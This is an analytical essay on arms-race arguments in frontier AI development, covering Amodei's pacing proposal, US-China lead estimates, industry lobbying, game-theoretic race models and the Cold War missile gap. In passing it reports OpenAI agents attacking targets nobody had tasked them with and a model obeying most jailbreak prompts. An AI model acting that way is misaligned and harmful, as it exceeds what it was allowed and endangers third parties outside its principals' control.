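# Testing arms-race arguments in AI development

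## The argument for keeping up with rivals

To make an arms-race argument is to argue that an actor should build a capability because a rival has it or will have it. Governments argued this way about battleships before the First World War and about bombers and missiles after the Second. Over the last decade, officials and companies have done the same about artificial intelligence, mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI at a given time. They use the argument to answer people who think building such models at full speed is too dangerous, replying that falling behind would be worse. They therefore call for matching, which means building a capability to equal or exceed a rival's.

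Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an unusually exact version of the argument in September 2026, in an essay that mainly argues for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for pacing, which means deliberately developing AI capabilities more slowly than companies could. He was persuaded by the fact that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and by an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. But he limited how much to slow down. As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the passage, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead, usually given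 in months. If American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects could pull ahead.

In this argument, developers can slow down to work on safety until they have used up their lead. Amodei gives two reasons for not slowing down beyond that point. First, the Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). Second, if those projects took these risks and no harm resulted, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

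Amodei also wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger, provided that developers used the time for alignment. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. On that estimate, the American lead is much shorter than the delay Amodei would like. This partly explains the rest of his programme. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as wanting the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". He also asks governments to withhold advanced chips from China, stop chip smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

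### Who has to keep up with whom

People who make the argument mean at least three different things by it.

Amodei's limit belongs to the country version of the argument, in which a country must match rival countries for fear of the harm a foreign state could do with a better model.

In the company version of the argument, developers must match their rivals because one that holds back alone loses customers, investors and staff to those that do not. Amodei assumes this in his plan. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with the same access as employees. But Amodei left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies and governments, which would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

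The safety version of the argument is that developers who care about safety must have systems as capable as those of developers who do not. Otherwise, according to this argument, they cannot study dangerous systems, defend anyone against them or influence how others build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, and that a safety-minded company can do more to raise its competitors' standards when it is in the lead. He rejected the cruder argument that careful developers must simply finish before careless ones, and he granted that a leading company also speeds up the field.

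Speakers switch between these versions without saying so. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the US Senate in 2018, after the scandal over Facebook data and Cambridge Analytica, he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats his testimony as an early case of a company using the China argument against regulation. Facebook's worry about its own business may have been reasonable, but the senators heard it as a worry about the country. An AI developer makes the same switch when it argues from the Chinese military threat to its own need for the best model. If the threat is real, the United States may need some American company at the frontier, but it does not follow that the country needs this particular developer there, or that this developer must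 keep up with its American competitors.

### The case for matching

The US administration makes the broadest form of the argument that countries must keep up with rivals. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House declared a race for global dominance and argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes Vice President Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Defense Secretary Hegseth, who said as he ordered AI into a range of military systems that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

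A serious reason to keep up with rivals is that restraint by one side does not by itself restrain the other. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the repeal of President Biden's safety order on that ground, saying the order had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Trump and Amodei disagree sharply about slowing down, as NDTV reports, but agree that China must not catch up.

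Anthropic made the case at length in *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper built around two scenarios. It argues first that powerful AI may strengthen repression. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and AI may remove that need. Anthropic's second argument concerns war. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Anthropic expects such capabilities to reach the field "in weeks, not years".

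Anthropic also argues that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression by making rivals expect to lose more than they would gain from attacking. The company expects China to be more willing to talk about AI safety when the United States is far ahead.

The paper's most safety-relevant claim is Anthropic's argument that a close race pressures companies to release models without prudent testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic also cites evidence that Chinese laboratories take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several models with a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. The difference is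 large, but it concerns refusals and is little evidence of which country's developers would keep control of a much more capable system. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download them and strip out the safeguards. An American lead delays the arrival of such models but does not prevent it.

Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, mainly by holding China back through tighter chip controls and curbs on distillation. This is a narrower request than matching rivals. A country can lengthen its lead by developing AI faster or by slowing the other side down, but only developing faster takes time away from safety testing. The same fear can therefore lead to two policies with quite different drawbacks. Holding China back also carries a risk, because Beijing can restrict the rare earths that go into American missiles and drones. According to NDTV, this is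 one reason the administration has moved cautiously.

### The case against

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh set out the main objections early, in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They saw danger both in an actual race and in talk of one. An actual race would reward developers for cutting corners on safety and governance and could raise the risk of conflict, and the talk could help bring the race about. Ó hÉigeartaigh still holds this view. He calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" (quoted in Transformer), partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

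The security dilemma, a standard idea in international relations, explains that worry. One state arms to protect itself. Its rival cannot tell whether the preparations are defensive or offensive, so it arms too, and both end up less safe. Arbel and Tokson argue that the language of racing creates this dilemma, since each round of investment looks to the other side like proof that the competition is real. They add that a state which believed its rival was about to gain a decisive weapon might prefer to strike first. Bauschard makes the same point about the overwhelming lead that Anthropic wants, which Americans may see as a margin of safety and Beijing as a sign that its time to act is running out. Deterrence and the security dilemma therefore predict opposite results from the same build-up, and deciding between them requires evidence.

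Arbel and Tokson's most original objection is that racing ahead often helps the rival advance too. The rival can fast-follow, progressing more cheaply by learning from, copying or buying what the leader has already developed. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It said little about how o1 worked, but the release proved that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies that ran to more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because they depend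 on factories and tacit skill.

Anthropic accepts much of this. It also warns in its paper that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line, and it treats distillation as a main reason why China stays close. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can stop distillation, and about recursive self-improvement, the building of better AI by AI. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, a few months' lead could compound into a lasting one. Arbel and Tokson, writing in May 2026, expected diminishing returns and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity instead. By September, Amodei was writing that recursive self-improvement had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. If he is right, their argument that leads are short-lived is weaker, and there is also less reason to feel reassured about the dangers of going fast.

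Other critics attack particular links in the argument. Bauschard asks what is meant by a lead, since one country may have the best model while the other has more factories running AI. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes "weeks, not years", citing its author's finding that more than ten general-purpose technologies took a long time to spread through economies and armed forces. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that authoritarian rule at home does not show that a country threatens others.

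China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board), and Transformer finds no concerted move by the state to centralise computing power for it. This counts against the idea that two governments are racing to build it. It counts less against Amodei's limit, because Chinese companies could be a few months behind the frontier even if their government cares mainly about factories.

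None of these critics wants the United States to give up its position. Bauschard accepts that the country cannot simply stop while China continues, and Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having. But the critics reject the idea that keeping this lead matters so much that there is no need to weigh costs and benefits.

### Who uses the argument, and for what

Companies have used the argument heavily in lobbying. Transformer traces the practice across several years, drawing on a forthcoming paper that its reporter wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others:

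- In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, while its chief executive argued against state AI laws.
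- OpenAI, in its comments on the AI Action Plan, mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including a request for looser copyright rules on training data.
- "Leading the Future", a political fund that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched, raised over $100 million to back candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that would help China gain superiority.

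In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

These cases show that companies use the argument and that it tends to favour what they want, but not that it changed a vote. We also cannot tell from them how much lobbying makes no such appeal to China, because the reporter was looking for cases that did.

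The argument is also used to support opposite policies. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap, and urged tighter control. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's account of how to beat China fits its business or its existing convictions. They cannot both be right about chips, but we cannot determine which is wrong from who profits.

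A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic, Amodei's company, is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic should set the pace, which is Karpf's main concern, but it has no bearing on how many months separate American from Chinese models. Anthropic's interest should reduce the weight given to its unsupported claims, especially when it alone holds the data, as with its counts of distillation attempts. Those claims should be checked against evidence that does not depend on the company. The same applies to critics, some of whom also have ties. Transformer, for example, discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

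### Five claims in one sentence

Testing an arms-race argument such as "we must stay ahead" requires splitting it into more definite claims. There are up to five, and data can contradict each separately. The gap claim is that the rival is ahead, level or about to catch up. The response claim is about what the rival will do if one speeds up or holds back, and it is usually that the rival will carry on regardless. The use claim is that the capability will serve the purpose that justified it. The benefit claim is that matching the rival prevents a harm. The cost claim is that the added risks and expense of matching are smaller than that harm.

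Amodei's limit on pacing contains all five, several of them unspoken.

| Claim | What the limit assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | American companies are ahead by a knowable number of months | Leads that differ widely from one capability to another |
| Response | Chinese projects keep their speed while American ones slow | Chinese progress that slows when there is less to copy |
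| Use | Democracies turn their better models into defence, and companies spend the months gained on safety | Armed forces that take years to adopt the models; months that go into products |
| Benefit | Staying ahead prevents Chinese military domination and Chinese recklessness | A Chinese lead too small or too brief to change what either side can do |
| Cost | Once the lead is gone, the danger of going faster is smaller than the danger of being behind | Alignment risks so large that second place is safer |

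The response claim matters more than it seems to. Let *L* be the lead and *s* the slowdown, both in months. Amodei's rule is that *s* must not exceed *L*, which is correct only if China's speed does not depend on America's. If Chinese laboratories lose *d* months because they have fewer American advances to learn from, the limit becomes *L* + *d*. ChinaTalk gives an example involving delayed releases. Suppose copying gives China about six months of progress, and American companies hold each new model back for another six months. Chinese laboratories then lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two countries may hardly change. These numbers are rough, but they show that the limit could be well above *L*.

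The weakest part of the argument is its claim about the harm of falling behind. Under Amodei's rule, a month of slowing changes from prudent to gravely dangerous as soon as the lead reaches zero. Yet a Chinese lead of a few weeks need not bring military domination, and if alignment is as far from solved as he fears, the last month of caution might be worth more than the last month of lead. He says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

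Every version of the argument needs the benefit and cost claims, because a rival's strength is a reason to act only if acting helps. The country version also needs the other three. An army can't deter anyone with a model it never adopts, and there is less need to keep up with China if it would slow down too or is years behind.

A company that seeks only revenue can drop the use claim from the company version, but the argument then gives a reason only to the company's owners. To give anyone else a reason, the company has to add that the public is better off with it in front, which is the safety version. The company version's response claim looks strong, because several competitors stand ready to take any customer who leaves. It is also the response claim that an agreement could most easily change. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, and a rule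 that binds every company removes most of the penalty for slowing.

The safety version depends most on the claims about use and benefit. Its defenders have to show that the extra capability goes into research and defence and not only into products, and that a weaker model would not have been enough. If last year's model is good enough for most safety research, the exact size of the gap hardly matters. They also have to defend a delicate claim about how rivals respond, namely that the careful developer's progress does not speed up careless developers so much that it outweighs the gains from its safety work. Amodei's admission that leading speeds up the field bears directly on this claim.

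### Comparing with what did not happen

Most of these claims are about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the action being judged. Researchers can try to measure the seven months by which Chinese models trail. Nobody can observe how far behind they would be with nothing to copy, so ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months comes from a calculation about computing power.

Simply comparing those who built a capability with those who did not often misleads because of selection bias, which arises when the cases studied, or those that received the capability, differ systematically from the rest. For example, states that arm heavily tend to have dangerous neighbours. If they then fight more wars, the cause may be the neighbours rather than the weapons.

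Difference-in-differences is a common way of reducing the problem. The researcher compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar unaffected group. In an invented example, a law makes some AI companies test their models for three months before release. Serious incidents at those companies fall from 20 a year to 12, and at similar companies outside the law they fall from 18 to 15. The first group improved by 8 and the second by 3, so the estimated effect of the law is 5 fewer incidents a year. Subtracting the second group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as better tools. The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. The method also needs a similar unaffected group, and no country is similar enough to China to serve as one in estimating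 how China would respond to an American slowdown.

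## When matching a rival is worth the risk

People who argue for matching a rival weigh the danger that the rival wins against the danger that hurried developers cause a disaster. Which danger should count for more depends on how likely and how bad each one is, and on how much one's own choice changes the odds. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a convenient way to set out this comparison.

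### Two rivals, two choices

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives one of the simplest versions. Two countries choose at the same time whether to hold back or to race, which means developing AI faster and less carefully. The first to develop artificial general intelligence receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to be first. If only one races, the other's chance of being first falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose *c*, the expected harm from a catastrophe such as losing control of the system.

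The table shows the payoffs for the invented values *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25. Each cell lists one's own payoff first and the rival's second.

| Catastrophe cost | Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 10 | Hold back | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| *c* = 10 | Race | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |
| *c* = 30 | Hold back | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| *c* = 30 | Race | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

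When *c* is 10, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 instead of 30 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 50 each, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a better deal by betraying the other, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both betrayed.

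When *c* is 30, racing is still best against a rival that races (30 instead of 10), but holding back is best against a rival that also holds back (60 instead of 50). This is a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone, so each should go after the stag only if the other will too.

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when *c* exceeds the gain from racing, which is 20 here. Racing raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, or 0.25, and being first is worth *A* − *B*, or 80, more than being second, so the gain is 0.25 × 80 = 20.

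A stag hunt can still end in a race, because each side has to trust the other. In the example, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival also holds back, multiplied by 30, is more than 20, so a country must be more than two-thirds sure of its rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a trust dilemma of this kind. Its premises, which people who favour racing often share, are that such AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first.

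*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be to turn the race into a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if its rival does. Let *W* be the value of winning safely, *D* the harm from losing control, and *p* the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, both get zero. Building against a rival that holds back is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which falls below zero once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size.

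That formula does not include the harm from losing the race, so increasing that harm does not turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. It does make trust harder, because a country that would suffer more from holding back alone must be more confident that its rival will hold back too.

Abraham and colleagues assume that a single racer creates the whole danger *c*, so a country that races because its rival is already racing adds no risk. This assumption favours matching and builds the cost claim into the model. If a second racer added danger worth more than 20, holding back would be best even against a rival that raced. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the assumption would change the game. Testing the cost claim therefore requires estimating how much danger the second racer adds, which may be much less than the total danger of AI or nearly equal to it.

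They also let the two countries choose repeatedly until one of them succeeds. Holding back is then easier to sustain if success is unlikely in any given round and the slower pace earns more in the meantime. The choice therefore depends on the profits from today's AI as well as the final prize.

### A test for matching

The same reasoning gives a test for a particular proposal. Matching pays if

Matching a rival is worth the risk when (fall in the chance that the rival wins × loss if it wins) > (rise in the chance of an accident × loss from an accident) + direct cost.

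The fall and the rise are both differences between matching and not matching, so estimating either one means estimating a counterfactual. The gap, response and use claims all bear on the size of the fall.

In an example with invented numbers, a rival's victory would cause a loss of 100 units and an accident would cause a loss of 400. Matching lowers the chance that the rival wins by 0.20, raises the chance of an accident by 0.04 and causes a direct loss of 2 units. The expected benefit is 0.20 × 100 = 20 and the expected loss is 0.04 × 400 + 2 = 18, so matching is worth the risk. If the rival speeds up in response, so that matching lowers its chance of winning by only 0.10, the benefit falls to 10 and matching is no longer worth the risk.

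Even without that response, the first result depended on a small difference in accident risk. If matching had raised the chance of an accident by 0.05 instead of 0.04, the loss would have been 22. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe to within a percentage point, so a result this close cannot justify either policy. It is more useful to find the break-even point and ask whether the evidence puts the true figure clearly above or below it. With the other numbers fixed, matching is worthwhile only if it adds less than 4.5 percentage points of accident risk.

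The rise in accident risk has to be a net figure. A careful developer that catches up might add 6 points of danger through its own haste and remove 2 by making it less likely that a careless rival gets there first, for a net rise of 4. Someone who holds the safety version of the arms-race argument may believe the second effect is larger, in which case accident risk is a reason to match the rival.

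The test compares matching only with doing nothing, so even when matching passes, another policy may be better. In the first calculation, matching had a net benefit of 2. Suppose that tighter chip controls would lower the rival's chance of winning by only 0.08, but would raise the chance of an accident by only 0.01 and cost 1. Their benefit would be 8 and their total cost 5, for a net benefit of 3.

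### Cutting corners to finish first

The accident term in the test rises if racers take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competing teams would cut them. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

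Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all have the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and taking the win from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases its risk of disaster rises by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero when *µ* is at least *en*.

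With *µ* = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving enmity lowers the chance to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. In this case, having fewer teams and having less enmity between them both make the race safer.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that disaster can become more likely when teams learn how capable they are. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, whether teams learn only their own capability or everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster, while a team with a lead of 1 can be completely safe. Anthropic's claim that close races push companies into releasing models without prudent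 testing relies on the same mechanism.

The paper does not provide evidence for that claim, however, because the mechanism is one of its assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit, that the first system built determines the outcome, and that nothing goes wrong beforehand that might serve as a warning. They did not measure *e* or *µ*, which sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.

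Safety might even help a company win, if customers abandon products that misbehave. A column in The New Indian Express reports that two chief executives made this point about misaligned AI agents, but it counters that OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders in the Hugging Face incident. Customers had no reason to leave over harm to somebody else. The trade-off between safety and speed may therefore depend on whether a product harms its customers or other people.

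### When a pause serves both sides

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a state could stop racing towards superintelligence out of pure self-interest. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Its authors include staff of the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe.

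Their model has two states, each of which races or pauses, and four parameters:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 (coming second costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes all).
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is a multiple of the value of a safe win.
- Uncertainty, *σ*, is how far luck can overcome the capability gap.

If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If a pausing state wins, there is none.

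This gives four kinds of race, which the paper calls worlds. In Preemption, both states race whatever the other does. Trust is the stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because being careless gives it the best chance of overtaking.

The formulas in the paper's appendix show how large *C* has to be before a state pauses. The figures below are for *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. The leader and laggard columns assume a gap wide enough to give the leader an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

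| A state pauses | Level states | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| if the rival pauses | above 1.6 | always | above 3.6 |
| even if the rival races | above 8.9 | above 1.4 | above 16.4 |

If losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good, two evenly matched states are in a stag hunt, where each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. With the wide gap they are in Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. So a wider lead makes the laggard harder to persuade to pause, contrary to Anthropic's expectation that China will be readier to talk about AI safety when it is far behind. The wider lead could still make the world safer than a race between equals. In Subversion the laggard wins about 38% of the time, and 15% of those wins end in catastrophe, so the total risk is about 6%. If two evenly matched states didn't trust each other and raced, the risk would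 be the full 15%.

The winner's advantage, *W*, matters just as much. For two evenly matched states, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost at which each would join the other in pausing, from 1.6 to 0.8. As the column in The New Indian Express points out, President Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins amounts to setting *W* at its maximum, where agreement is hardest. If second place is tolerable, the belief that only winning matters could keep a race going.

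Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure after reading surveys of researchers' guesses about the risk. The median guess for human extinction is around 5%, and they went higher to include other irreversible disasters. They have no measurement of *C* or *W* either. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control consists of open letters, polls and safety summits, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Such public alarm is weak evidence of how heads of government compare catastrophe with defeat, and Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" in September 2026.

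The formulas also make pausing look better than it may be. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no danger. A real moratorium would postpone the benefits, and careful builders might fail too. Although the authors describe *σ* in terms of doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, the formulas don't represent that doubt, because one state always wins the race.

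### Companies that share a danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three AI companies, rather than states, in a takeoff period. This period begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning a commercial prize over that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any of the three companies wipes out all of them.

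Each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the added danger, because the rest falls on its two rivals. In the invented example where the rival speeds up, matching has a benefit of 10 and a cost of 18. A company that counted only a third of the accident loss would put the cost at about 7 and match the rival. Gan leaves out harm to the public, so a real company may count an even smaller fraction of the harm.

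| What the companies do | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows sharply, the others adjust | – | 57% |
| A common rule adds at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule without that limit | 69 months | 6% |

A company that holds back alone achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that the same restraint would bring if it bound everyone. Its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 35%, but they still race. These results favour the company version's claim that restraint by one developer achieves little, and its remedy of a rule that covers all developers. The third row is discouraging for Amodei's plan, because even a 12-month delay, longer than the seven-month American lead over China, leaves most of the danger. However, Gan did not model foreign competitors, so the paper does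 not show whether a longer delay would be worth losing the lead.

All these numbers depend on inputs that nobody has measured. Gan took the 75% risk, the 18 months and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the calculation as illustrative. If racing carried a 25% risk instead, the common rule would lower it to about 4%, and the gap between racing and coordination would shrink from 69 percentage points to 21.

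Gan also assumed that racing companies devote half their computing power to capabilities, then chose the strength of commercial competition that would make them do so. The paper therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to make companies race this hard, but it is not evidence that competition does so. When the risk is below about 12%, no strength of competition produces the assumed half, because companies' impatience and disregard for the danger to others would already lead them to devote more than that.

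The case for slowing down also depends on how fast safety research progresses. Slower development gives researchers more time to learn, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. If they learned nothing in that time, delay would only add danger, so the racing companies would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. Gan set the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause early in the period would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, a target that also comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement. Evidence on how much a month of research improves safety would be more useful here than a more elaborate model.

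### From a model to a real race

Models with different assumptions can support opposite policies on disclosure. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, concluded that secrecy makes restraint harder. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which gives it more reason to break a tacit agreement to hold back. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they have no such agreement to break. The case for requiring developers to disclose what they have built therefore depends partly on whether rivals can observe each other and respond in time.

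Fudenberg and Koh also describe a strategy that resembles Amodei's limit. The leader gets somewhat ahead of safety research, then waits for either the research or the rival to catch up. If the rival catches up first, both firms stop, provided they are not too far beyond what safety research can handle. When the danger is high, this strategy can last without any agreement, because each firm would lose its own profits in a disaster. When the danger is low, only racing lasts, and at levels in between, either racing or this strategy can last. Applying this result to American and Chinese developers would require knowing which range they are in.

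The fact that both sides are racing does not show which payoffs they face. In the payoff table, rivals in a prisoner's dilemma race, and so do rivals in a stag hunt who distrust each other. Rivals would also race in what game theorists call deadlock, where both prefer a world in which everyone builds to one in which nobody does. Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for military spending make each side's build-up depend on the other's, and equations like these could fit all three cases equally well. Experiments with human players, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), can show how people behave under payoffs that the experimenters choose, but not which payoffs governments and companies face.

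The three cases call for different policies. Distrustful rivals in a stag hunt need a way to check on each other, and once each is sure the other is holding back, neither gains by racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, checking is not enough because each side would still gain by racing, so an agreement also needs penalties. In deadlock, neither side wants an agreement. Telling the cases apart requires evidence of what each side would do if it were confident that the other was holding back.

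## Measuring how far ahead or behind a rival is

The gap claim can be hard to test, even though it seems like the easiest part of an arms-race argument to check because it concerns things that somebody could in principle count. Between 1957 and 1961, American intelligence agencies forecast several times as many Soviet missiles as the Soviet Union built.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit that October. In December, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Howard Stoertz, in a 1968 review for the CIA included in the agency's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), judged this the greatest of the overestimates.

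The agencies then lowered their forecasts, but not nearly enough. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a secret estimate completed in February 1960 and later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, predicted 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* put the current number of launchers at 10 to 25. Stoertz wrote that even this was somewhat high, so the forecast was more than five times the actual number.

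The table shows both estimates, with the dissenting figures of the Air Force's intelligence chief.

| Estimate of ICBM launchers | 1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |

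*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study by Bird and Bird, credits photographs from the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites with improving US estimates of Soviet missile strength. By September 1961 analysts had identified three ICBM bases under construction, the most advanced of which had eight launchers. They believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and many of the sites they had suspected were empty.

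The agencies were badly wrong about the missiles that could reach America, but they did much better on the shorter-range missiles that threatened Europe. In 1960 they forecast about 250 launchers for these by mid-1961, and later evidence pointed to 250 to 300.

US intelligence analysts misjudged the Soviet ICBM force partly because they knew a lot about Soviet tests and very little about production. In a 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, they admitted to "serious gaps" in their information on production and deployment. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote in a draft briefing in February 1961 that his staff would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because the weapon was too important to leave out.

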